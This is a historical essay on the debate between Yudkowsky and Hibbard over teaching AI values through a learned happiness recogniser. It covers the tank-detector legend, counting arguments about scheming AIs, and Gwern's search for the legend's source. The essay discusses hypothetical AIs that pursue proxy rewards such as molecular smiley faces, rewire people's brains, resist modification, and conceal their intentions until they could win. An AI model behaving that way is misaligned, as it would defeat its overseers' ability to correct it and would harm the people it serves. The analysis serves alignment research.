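# Yudkowsky's tank-detector story and the case against teaching AI values by labelled examples

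## Hibbard's proposal and the tank story told against it, 2001 to 2008

The tank-detector story is a cautionary tale about machine learning. Researchers train a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the program learns to detect the weather instead. It passes the researchers' tests but fails in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the story in a book chapter that he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He used it to argue against a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard had suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, could take its values from a machine that had learned to recognise human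 happiness.

Their dispute often mixes three questions: whether a system can learn the concept its makers have in mind, whether it will then pursue that concept, and whether the concept was the right goal. A machine might learn the concept of happiness correctly but pursue something else, or it might pursue happiness exactly as its makers described it and leave people worse off.

In supervised learning, a person collects items such as photographs and pairs each with the answer the system should give. These pairs are called labelled examples. The system is often a neural network, a program containing many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The aim is for the network to label new items correctly, so researchers usually keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished network on them. This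 is called a held-out test.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and comes to favour whatever earns reward, without being given correct answers. The term does not specify a learning algorithm. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Nearly all of his own proposal concerns where the motives should come from.

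### Emotions in place of laws

Hibbard wanted an alternative to rules of conduct. The best-known rules for robots come from a 1942 science-fiction story by Isaac Asimov. In it, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself so far as the other two laws allow. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected that laws are inevitably ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also thought that governing behaviour by laws repeated the mistake of expert systems, programs meant to reach intelligence through a fixed set of hand-written rules. In his 2002 paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he added that there is no safeguard if the machines interpret their own laws, and that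 if humans interpret them, the complexity of the cases will overwhelm them.

Hibbard proposed giving machines emotions instead of laws. He used the word to mean the values that reinforce learning, such as those animals have for eating, reproducing and avoiding pain. The intelligent machine would have one primary, innate emotion, "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that happy people reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappy people discourage it. The complex machines would also learn to predict future human happiness, roughly as investors' programs predict the prices of securities, and these predictions would serve as values too.

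Prediction matters because the consequences of an action often arrive late, after many other actions, which makes it hard for a learner to work out which action led to the reward. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Hibbard proposed that the machine simulate possible futures, where the gap between action and result is short, and learn from the simulated outcomes. He expected such a machine to weigh people's immediate gratification against their long-term happiness, much as people do for themselves. Hibbard (2002) told Yudkowsky on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, that planning and reasoning about goals would emerge from reinforcement learning once it included such a simulation.

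Hibbard had also considered some ways his proposal could go wrong. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and attends to the one in need. He wanted the machines to have no values in their own interest, and he suggested predicted health and wealth as values alongside happiness. When Yudkowsky later quoted the proposal in his chapter, he stopped one sentence before the mention of health and wealth. The omission makes the proposal look somewhat less developed than it was, although a machine would also need some way of recognising health and wealth, which would raise the same doubts.

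In December 2002 Yudkowsky asked on the list what would keep a machine's values in place once it could rewrite itself. Hibbard (2002) replied that the machine would predict how each contemplated change would affect its values and refrain from changes that harmed them, so that its development would be "locked into serving human happiness". As an analogy, he suggested asking any sane mother whether she would modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. The reply is reasonable, but if the recogniser of happiness is slightly wrong, a machine that protects its values will also protect the error. Yudkowsky also asked how the design would recover from philosophical errors by its programmers. Hibbard called that "a major issue for any design" and advised approaching the dangerous level of capability slowly.

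### Two kinds of failure

In *Two draft papers*, a message sent to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) shared two draft chapters for a forthcoming volume on global catastrophic risks and invited readers to report gross mistakes. One of the chapters became Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Much of it concerns what Yudkowsky calls Friendly AI, an AI deliberately built to have particular, beneficial motives. In the sixth section, he divides the ways of failing to build such an AI into two categories, which he admits are informal and fuzzy.

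Philosophical failure means trying to build the wrong thing, so that even complete success would help nobody. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism, or any other favourite political system, sincerely believing it will make people happy. That choice combines a value judgement (it would be good if people were happier and worked fewer hours) with an empirical belief (communism will bring this about). A capable AI could correct the empirical belief. Yudkowsky remarks that an AI built before Copernicus would not have believed forever that the Sun circles the Earth just because its programmers did. But an AI whose goal is communism itself, rather than the happiness communism was meant to bring, has no reason to abandon communism if the evidence shows that it fails to make people happy.

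Technical failure means that code runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does. Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's paragraph on emotions in his section on technical failure. He disputes that Hibbard's procedure would produce a machine that aims at happy people, and he uses the tank story as evidence. He does not dispute in this section that happy people are a good goal.

### The tanks and the weather

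In Yudkowsky's version, the US Army wants to use neural networks to detect camouflaged enemy tanks. The researchers have 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on 50 of each until it classifies all 100 correctly. Because the network might simply have memorised those answers, they test it on the remaining 100 photographs, and it gets every one right without further training. They hand the work to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that the network did no better than chance in its own tests. The cause was the weather, which had matched the labels perfectly in the researchers' photographs.

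The researchers in the story were careful, and their test ruled out memorisation. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would have had to guess at the new ones, and the chance of guessing 100 yes-or-no answers correctly is one in 2^100. The true error rate was probably below 3 per cent, since a network with that error rate would classify 100 such photographs without a mistake only about one time in twenty. But this estimate applied only to photographs collected the way theirs were, with every tank photographed on a cloudy day.

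| What the network might have learned | 100 training photographs | 100 held-out photographs | The Pentagon's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to each training photograph | All right | About half right | About half right |
| Cloudy means "yes", sunny means "no" | All right | All right | About half right |
| Tank means "yes", no tank means "no" | All right | All right | All right |

The two middle columns cannot separate the weather rule from the tank rule, because both rules give the same answer for every photograph the researchers owned. Ten thousand more photographs from the same collection would not have helped. Only a picture on which the rules disagree (a tank in sunshine or an empty wood under cloud) could have exposed the fault. The Pentagon evidently had some. Suppose that half of its pictures showed tanks, and that the same share *c* of the pictures with tanks and of those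 without were cloudy. The weather rule is then right on a fraction ½*c* + ½(1 − *c*) of them, which is one half for any value of *c* and matches the chance performance in the story.

Yudkowsky made the general point in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*. Past success gives a statistical guarantee of future success only if the training problems and the real ones are drawn independently from the same source. Even a slight difference in context removes that guarantee. The system may still work, but the test results are no longer grounds for expecting it to. Yudkowsky describes this as a problem with deep solutions but no quick patches.

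### From tanks to smiles

The chapter then moves from photographs of tanks to photographs of faces. Yudkowsky imagines a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asks whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a real smile. If a superintelligence had that network hard-wired as its source of reward, he asks, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" In a later critique, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) observes that the question was not rhetorical, since Yudkowsky goes on to answer yes. Yudkowsky does qualify that answer with "may".

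*Magical Categories* illustrates the step with a toy dataset. The AI is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and several frowns and cats, a boat and a car, all labelled negative. Later, as a superintelligence, it encounters things that were not in its training data, including a new human smile, galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One rule for extending the labels counts only the human smile as positive, while another also counts the molecular smiley faces. Both rules fit every training label, just as the weather rule and the tank rule did, so the data alone do not determine which one the AI will adopt.

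The scenario depends on a feature missing from the tank story, which is that Hibbard's machine acts to bring about whatever its recogniser rewards. A tank detector only classifies the photographs it is given. Yudkowsky argues that while Hibbard's machine is weak, it may have no way to produce a rewarded sight except by doing tasks for people, which makes them smile. Its makers see a helpful machine and happy users. Once it is superhumanly intelligent and has its own nanotechnology (the ability to build things molecule by molecule), it can make objects that never existed during training, and it may be far easier to satisfy the recogniser with tiny faces than with contented people. The machine is then partly responsible for the change of context. The better it becomes at searching for rewarded situations, the more likely it is to find ones that its makers never thought to label.

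Yudkowsky had put an earlier version of the argument to Hibbard three years before the draft. In a message of May 2003, which Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply on the SL4 list, Yudkowsky wrote that happiness as read from faces, voices and body language could be satisfied by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said such a system would appear to work for as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins, or for as long as it calculated that it could not win the fight. The second reason assumes that the AI conceals its intentions until the odds favour it. The passage on smiley faces in the 2008 chapter relies only on the first, so it needs fewer assumptions. Even a machine that had no intention of deceiving anyone would pass every test its makers could set while it was weak.

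The story also ends more mildly than the scenario, because the Pentagon noticed the fault and sent the network back. Yudkowsky assumes that programmers can change an AI's code without its consent only during a developmental stage, while they are still smarter than it is. After that, they must rely on the goals they have already given it, because a smarter AI may resist correction and would probably win. His draft said that a superhuman AI "surely could not be modified without its consent". The version printed in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), has "very unlikely" instead.

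Yudkowsky argues that an AI intelligent enough to know what its programmers meant would act on that knowledge only if something in its code made their meaning matter. Nobody hands the code to the AI for inspection, he writes: "The code is the AI." He allows that people might one day write something like DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), an instruction from an old programmers' joke, but notes that Hibbard's proposal doesn't include it. Even then, an AI whose version of DWIM was to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewrite their brains so that they were satisfied. The tank story doesn't support this part of the argument, which concerns what a system will pursue, because the tank detector had no representation of what its makers meant and pursued no goal.

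Two footnotes qualify the passage. In one, Yudkowsky concedes that the tank story, often cited as fact, may be apocryphal and that he could find no first-hand report, but he maintains that such failures are a major practical concern when building neural networks. In the other, he records that Hibbard, after reading a draft, denied that the analogy applies to reinforcement learning in general, and that Hibbard regards the 2001 proposal as superseded by a 2004 paper. The later design has two layers. In the first, people's expressions of agreement reinforce the machine's recognition of happiness, and in the second, recognised happiness reinforces its actions. The version of the footnote in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book describes both layers but omits that they replace the earlier proposal.

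## Hibbard's replies and the dispute over classification, 2006 to 2014

On 5 June 2006, the day after Yudkowsky circulated the draft chapter, Hibbard sent three complaints to the same mailing lists. He said he had never suggested that machines should learn to recognise happiness with neural networks like the army's, so Yudkowsky was explaining how someone else's idea had failed. He argued that engineers able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that read faces and voices better than any person, and that tiny pictures of smiley faces would not fool it. He also objected that Yudkowsky was attacking a design he himself had replaced in 2004.

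Yudkowsky replied the next day in an email that Hibbard later posted on his website with the rest of the exchange. He wrote that the fault was general to supervised learning and that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm without it. He argued that anyone can defend an unspecified design by promising that the real one will be better. By that standard, he could claim that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation issue. He said he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal, while others had made similar mistakes only in conversation or email.

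On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or that it can produce intelligence but must then fail to produce friendliness. Hibbard thought the tank detector was plainly a failure of intelligence, and that the smiley-face scenario assumed a machine that was intelligent in general but absurdly unintelligent in the one part that recognised people. In his web reply, he called it a contradiction for the AI to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He added that even simple networks can be trained to tell the two apart. That is true, but somebody has to think to supply smiley faces as labelled examples, and Yudkowsky was worried about objects nobody had thought of.

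In his last email, of 15 June, Hibbard explained why the choice of algorithm mattered to him. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a formal statement of a problem, which many kinds of algorithm can solve. His examples were evolution, in which survival and reproduction reinforce genetic mutations, and science, in which agreement with experiment reinforces theories. He believed that human brains also work this way, using complex algorithms that nobody yet understood, so he took the failure of one primitive network as evidence against that network only. If Yudkowsky thought the whole framework inadequate for intelligence, Hibbard wrote, he should argue for that, and friendliness would then be moot: "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat."

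### Agreement as the teacher

In the two-layer design of 2004, the machine never stops learning what happiness looks like, because agreement from the people it currently recognises keeps reinforcing its recogniser. Hibbard thought this safer than a fixed recogniser because the world would change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. People might take other physical forms, for instance, and still want the machine to count them as human. He told Yudkowsky that he now repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure it would inevitably have ended badly.

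Hibbard expected the new design to classify as people do. People constantly rely on agreeing about what belongs in which class, and they agree well enough to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the same classes if its classifications were rewarded for agreeing with those of humans. Borderline cases would remain, since people dispute those too, but nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human.

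Part of this argument is weak. Hibbard reasoned that because humans learn by reinforcement and reach a consensus, a superintelligence that learns by reinforcement will classify within that consensus too. But humans also share an evolved kind of brain, which a machine need not have. The reward for agreement is a better reason, because it would supply new labels as circumstances changed. The tank researchers lacked such labels. One photograph of an empty wood under cloud, labelled "no tank", would have counted against the weather rule.

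On 6 June, Yudkowsky had already answered the idea that people could keep correcting the AI. He argued that a weak AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody labels any for it. Once it is a superintelligence, people's "frantic frowns" count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles. This argument assumes there is no long period in between when the AI can make a few such faces and people can still correct it. If there were one, Hibbard's change of design would matter more than Yudkowsky allowed when he said he saw no relevant difference between the two versions.

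### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply on 12 June, in another email that Hibbard posted. He said that he was alleging a failure of friendliness, and that the supposed contradiction confused discriminating with classifying. Discriminating between two photographs means finding that they are not identical, which a program can do by comparing their 0s and 1s. A superintelligence could certainly discriminate between a molecular smiley face and a human smile, and so could an ordinary network. Classifying photographs means deciding which of many different ones belong together. That takes information the photographs do not contain, since nothing in a picture marks it as a good example.

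He illustrated this with an earlier version of the toy dataset in the blog post *Magical Categories*. The earlier version has dogs instead of frowns, with 15 training items and 18 that the AI meets after becoming a superintelligence.

| Items | Number | Rule A: human smiles | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: smiles | 3 | Plus | Plus |
| Training: dogs, cats, boats, a car | 12 | Minus | Minus |
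| Later: smiles | 2 | Plus | Plus |
| Later: dogs, cats, boats | 8 | Minus | Minus |
| Later: galaxies, nanofactories | 5 | Minus | Minus |
| Later: molecular smiley faces | 3 | Minus | Plus |

The rules differ on three of the 33 items, and all three arrive after training. Programmers who don't know which rule the AI used to sort the training items cannot know how it will sort those three.

Yudkowsky made the same point by reversing the tank story. He imagined that the researchers had wanted a weather detector, used the same pictures and labels with a slightly different algorithm, and found to their dismay that the network had learned to detect tanks. They might then have complained that a really intelligent system could not be so stupid as to confuse sunny days with cloudy ones. Greater intelligence would not help in either case, even in a neural network the size of a planet, because both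 rules classify the examples correctly.

This resolves the contradiction as Hibbard had stated it, because a machine can accurately distinguish a face from a smiley face and still treat both as rewarding. Hibbard had asked for a machine that recognises emotions "as accurately as any human", and he conceded that it was better to say that the machine classifies them as humans do. But he still claimed that a reward for agreement would bring this about.

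Yudkowsky answered that claim by applying the same problem to the recognition of agreement. The 2004 machine must recognise agreement before it can learn from it, so he replaced the smiley faces with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". The AI would need some way to tell that these are bad examples of agreement and that a person saying the same words is a good one. Hibbard's design makes this harder because the machine learns from the humans it currently recognises. If it ever classified the speakers as human, it would start learning from them too.

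### Counting the possible rules

In August 2008 Yudkowsky turned the exchange into *Magical Categories* and added a counting argument. For example, an image of three pixels, each black or white, can take 2^3 = 8 forms. A classification assigns yes or no to each form, so there are 2^8 = 256 classifications. Suppose a learner has seen five of the images with their labels. Three images remain unlabelled, so 2^3 = 8 classifications fit what it has seen. For each unseen image, four of those eight give the label yes and four give no. A learner that treats all 256 classifications alike therefore has no basis for guessing an image's label until someone labels that image.

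Yudkowsky's own case was a black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible pictures, a number nearly 20,000 digits long, and 2^(2^65536) ways of classifying them. Any realistic set of examples would fit an enormous number of these classifications, so learning from examples must depend almost entirely on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. He warned that this bias "may not match what the user has in mind".

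Yudkowsky had illustrated the benefit of such a bias six months earlier, in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), with a textbook exercise about choosing days for tennis. Four attributes, such as sky and wind, give 24 kinds of day and 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible concepts of a good day. If the learner considers only rules that require particular values of some attributes and ignore the rest, the number falls to 109. Each well-chosen example can then rule out about half of the remaining rules, so the learner needs only a handful of examples. But it can never learn a rule such as "sunny or warm", because the format cannot express it.

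So the count shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that the bias will be a bad one. A reader of *Magical Categories* objected at once that the argument, taken to its conclusion, implied that neural networks, and induction in general, could never work, when in fact they often do. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope later developed this objection against an argument in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which considers whether training would produce schemers, AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power afterwards. The argument is that very many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so other things being equal one should expect a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which one should expect an X rather than a Y if a space holds many more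 Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. They used an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions get all 992 examples right, and almost all of them give nonsense on other problems. Going by the count alone, one would have expected the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else instead of learning to add.

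Networks can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do badly on new images, and found many such networks close to the good one that ordinary training reaches. The bad networks scored below 53 per cent on new images, where chance was 50, and the good one scored 98.5. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like drawing a rule at random, and that counting the possible rules gives no information about which one training will find.

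Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that the parody misused the mathematics and so gave no lesson about scheming. Another commenter tried to save the counting argument by counting programs instead of the functions they compute. In a network with a megabyte of memory, or eight million bits, a table of memorised answers that fills half the memory leaves four million bits free to hold anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 versions of it. A short program that does the task properly leaves far more bits free and so exists in far more versions. By this count, networks should generalise, as they do. A sceptic in the same discussion wondered what counting still contributes once some possibilities get more weight than others. One can count lottery tickets to conclude that a given ticket will probably lose, because every ticket has the same chance. But after a coin has landed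 heads 600 times in 1,000, one can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though nearly every possible value is wrong.

The repaired argument is about simplicity, and Yudkowsky had made it in those terms by 2011. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an online version of the 2014 critique, quotes him as saying that, even after a million training cases, nobody can take for granted that the "inductively simplest boundary" around the positive ones will exclude every molecular smiley face the AI could engineer. The parody does not apply to this version, which assumes a learner that generalises well by preferring simple rules. The weather rule was also simple, and a network that adopted it would have passed a held-out test as easily as Goldstein's good network did. Belrose and Pope also cite results in which performance carried over to rather different test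 data, and how far that extends has to be settled by experiment rather than by counting.

*Magical Categories* also makes a non-numerical argument. Yudkowsky imagines training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether it would be murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose case became a long legal battle. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that trouble people about her case played no part in producing the labels, and no method of induction could recover them. On this view, the boundary of a word like "smile" or "alive" depends partly on moral judgements that people make only when a new case forces them to. Hibbard's proposal that the machine keep consulting humans looks more useful here than anywhere else in the dispute, provided the machine asks before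 it acts.

### A perfect recogniser of the wrong thing

Towards the end of the post, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds completely, and the AI learns a concept that covers every facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and no others. The AI still seems to work while it is weak, but when it is powerful enough, it will "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies of it.

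The system in this scenario classifies the faces correctly, since they are human and smiling. The fault is that its reward differs from what people want, even when the system measures it perfectly. Better examples, which can correct a misclassification, could only make the machine pursue the wrong target more exactly. The tank story therefore has no bearing on this second argument, because the researchers in it wanted to find tanks, and a network that found them would have served them well.

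The scenario is a little unfair to Hibbard, who wanted machines to value happiness and treated faces, voices and body language as evidence of it. A perfect recogniser of happiness would not count a face wired into a smile, but it might count happiness produced by a drug. One reader, who thought the smiley faces were about the worst example Yudkowsky could have picked, suggested an AI that puts something in the water supply to make everyone profoundly content.

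### Knowing human values and caring about them

The most substantial defence of Hibbard's side came from Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later. Commenting on *Magical Categories*, Legg agreed that rewarding an AI for happy faces was a bad idea, but he held that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. A superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, he argued, but not because it had failed to distinguish smiling faces from happy people. Unlike the tank detector, which had learned from scratch on a few clearly biased examples, it would have vast and varied information and would form good models of happiness, kindness and wisdom. Legg suspected that people could then open its "brain", find those models and make them its goals without great difficulty.

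Yudkowsky answered later in the thread that no single deep abstraction fits a given thing, since an apple is something red, a product of evolution and a good for sale. He also used Legg's point against him, arguing that if a superintelligence does not confuse smiles with happiness, a machine rewarded for smiles will go on pursuing smiles. Legg replied that human morality is all around us, in soap operas, politics and a friend's phone call about a break-up, and that nobody can predict people without understanding it. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would learn what people believe to be right, and what would make them say yes. But to predict Bob, who thinks there is a diamond in a locked safe, the AI only needs to know what Bob believes, whether or not the diamond is there. In the same way, he argued, an AI has no need to work out what people would want if they knew all the facts, unless its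 goals already depend on that.

By then Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to. Legg had said in passing that a machine with a good model of human ethics would not necessarily adopt it as a goal, and Yudkowsky allowed that the step from such a model to the ideal he had in mind might be short. They still disagreed about how hard it would be to turn a concept the machine had learned for its own purposes into its goal.

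Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, gave this distinction its best-known form in a 2013 post called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, and returned to it in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He argued that a superintelligence would know how to act morally, or could easily find out, but that knowing would not make it care. An early AI might also be able to program better AIs without understanding human values well, and by the time one of its successors did understand them, it might be too late to change what that successor wanted. A commenter objected that Bensinger had created the problem by assuming that the machine's goals were separate from everything else it learned. If its moral sense could grow along with its other abilities, the commenter argued, there would be no gap between what it knew and what it cared about. Bensinger replied that the problem to be solved was how to get a machine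 to learn the right preferences and adopt them.

In 2014 Loosemore revived Hibbard's contradiction and added that programmers could include checking code that makes the AI consult them whenever its plans seem to depart from their intentions. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would not check with them first. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky's example, which depends on telling the AI to maximise satisfaction. But someone would still have to build a check that reliably recognises when a plan departs from what people meant.

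### The error Hibbard admitted

In September 2012 Hibbard published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He acknowledged that the AI he had described in the column would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". He called this an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described, and said that a new paper of his own superseded the idea.

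In Hibbard's account, the machine correctly recognises people and their satisfaction, but goes wrong because changing people is an easier way to satisfy them than improving their lives. The error is therefore in the target, whereas Yudkowsky had used the tank story to allege an error in recognition. It resembles the forced smiles of 2008, and is closer still to the remark in Yudkowsky's chapter about an AI that rewrites its programmers' brains. Hibbard still rejected the claim about smiley faces, and called it moot now that he had admitted what he considered the true error. It may be moot for the design Hibbard had withdrawn, but the problem remains for any other design that relies on a learned recogniser.

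Hibbard also conceded more in the note than he had in 2006, when he gave up only the hard-wired recogniser. He now withdrew the idea in all its published versions, including the 2004 paper, which he had urged Yudkowsky to quote because it contained nothing he had yet repudiated.

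## Whether the tank story ever happened

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about what the tank story implied, not whether it was true. Yudkowsky had conceded in a footnote that he could find no first-hand report. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, thought the story would be a useful example for AI safety if somebody could find its source, so he looked for it. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay he later expanded, Gwern (2011) concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told".

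### The search for a source

Gwern's first attempt to trace the story failed. He and several others kept looking for more than five years and found only authors who cited one another. He then collected about twenty versions from books, lecture notes, newspapers and internet forums, and arranged them by date. The earliest he found in print is a 1992 article by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, well-known critics of AI. A television documentary had included a similar account in November 1991. Two people remembered hearing the story even earlier, one on a master's course in 1990 and the other in 1984, in a version with pigeons instead of a neural network.

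Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the 1992 article introduces the episode as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus told it again in a 1992 book, in nearly the same words, but left out "the legend of". Neither text names a source. Readers of the LessWrong forum, in a thread called *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, had suggested that the story came from target-recognition data gathered at Fort Carson, an army base. But the army collected those data in 1993, after the story was in print.

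The story's details vary considerably across four versions, which appear in the Dreyfus brothers' article, a 2002 introductory lecture at Rice University, a 2011 video of Marvin Minsky (one of the founders of AI research), and a 2012 beginner's guide by Blay Whitby, who calls the story an urban myth.

| Version | What the system had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How the fault came to light |
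|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows, present only on the sunny day when the tanks were there | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Flattering photographs under blue skies versus blurred spy photographs | Robot tanks in a field test fired at nothing or at everything |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Overall darkness, because the two rolls of film had been developed differently | Somebody noticed within a few hours |
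| Whitby, 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | The angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

The tanks were photographed in sunshine in the Dreyfus brothers' version and under cloud in Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's version has 200 photographs, with half held back for testing, as does a web page that Neil Fraser wrote in 1998. Fraser thought the story might be apocryphal but that this didn't really matter. In some other versions, the network fails as soon as the researchers try it on the held-back photographs. In Yudkowsky's version it passes that test, so the fault is a different one.

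Contradictions alone don't prove that nothing happened, because people garble true stories too. Gwern compares the tank story with a piece of AI folklore about the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers supposedly expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That tale is badly distorted, but it can be traced to a real document, a 1955 proposal for ten people to spend two months trying to make a significant advance. The citations for the tank story go back no further than Dreyfus. Minsky's account doesn't identify an original project either, since he gives no name, date or institution. He is more specific in another anecdote in the same video, about a friend in Italy whose machine could tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky says he personally spotted that it was reading the notes in one corner of the page. Kaufman adds that many people would have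 worked on a project like the tank detector, yet none has come forward to set the record straight.

### A question from the audience

The best clue to the story's origin is an email that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, sent to Yudkowsky on 26 February 2013. Fredkin wrote that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker show how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say in the email that anyone had tested this.

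Gwern connects this talk with a project that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on at the electronics company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. They published a paper on their method in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had recognised tanks in aerial photographs well enough for the Army agency funding the work to classify the final reports. The agency then moved the promised funding to a group working on optical methods. Kanal mentioned no failure, and Gwern found none in the 1964 paper.

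The project's image processing also makes a failure over brightness less likely. Before classifying a photograph, the researchers applied an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point with its surroundings. In its simplest digital form, it takes four times the brightness of a point, *p*, and subtracts the brightness of its four neighbours:

L = 4*p* − (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

Suppose the point and three of its neighbours have brightness 60 and the fourth neighbour, across the edge of a tank, has brightness 20. Then L = 240 − 200 = 40. If the whole picture is 50 units brighter, L = 440 − 400, which is still 40. In an area of even brightness, L is zero, however bright the area. The output therefore keeps edges and discards the overall level. A preliminary report from 1962 notes that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

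This rules out less than it may seem to. A longer exposure multiplies brightness instead of adding a fixed amount, so it would strengthen the edges too. Shadows also have edges, and in the Dreyfus version the network learned shadows. Gwern answers part of this by observing that the photographs seem to have been taken in similar lighting and from too low an altitude to show clouds. His introduction says that the original research could not have had the problem, but his detailed discussion is more tentative. He finds the 1964 description of the Laplacian somewhat opaque and says only that it is unclear whether the method could have learned overall brightness at all.

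The project, the classification of its reports and Fredkin's email are all documented. The rest is Gwern's reconstruction. He supposes that Fredkin heard Kanal and Randall's work presented, that nobody could answer his question on the spot, and that people who repeated the exchange gradually turned the question into a finding. In his account, later tellers had to invent a way for the researchers to discover their mistake, and Dreyfus gave the story its lasting form. This is plausible, but Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the project. He also described a "random net" that could be trained, which is an odd description of Kanal and Randall's system because they set its weights by statistical calculation instead of repeated correction.

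Theirs wasn't the only such project. Gwern argues that if the story had come from another Army programme, there would be reports of it by now, and that early neural-network researchers seem to have paid little attention to tanks. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor's report that the US government released in 2005, describes a programme he doesn't mention. Its engineers trained an adaptive classifier on aerial photographs. On new photographs, it correctly identified 88.9 per cent of the tanks but only 61.4 per cent of the backgrounds. These results are far from the legend's perfect score, and the report probably came too late to be the work Fredkin heard about. But it says that several organisations were working on the problem, and complains that companies seemed to choose test photographs to suit their own devices, "since good results promote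 any program". A mistake like the one in the story could easily have happened under those conditions.

The classified reports leave some room for doubt. Kanal was describing his own work, and a later test that went badly could have stayed secret. Still, he and Randall went on publishing about the problem. Their 1968 paper with a colleague, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), sets out the requirements for a machine that screens aerial photographs. The requirements include a detection rate of 95 per cent, but only for "unobscured, uncamouflaged targets". If their project is the origin of the story, people probably added the camouflage when retelling it. Because of the secrecy, nobody can prove the story false, but there is no positive evidence that it is true.

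### Bubbles, boats and datasets

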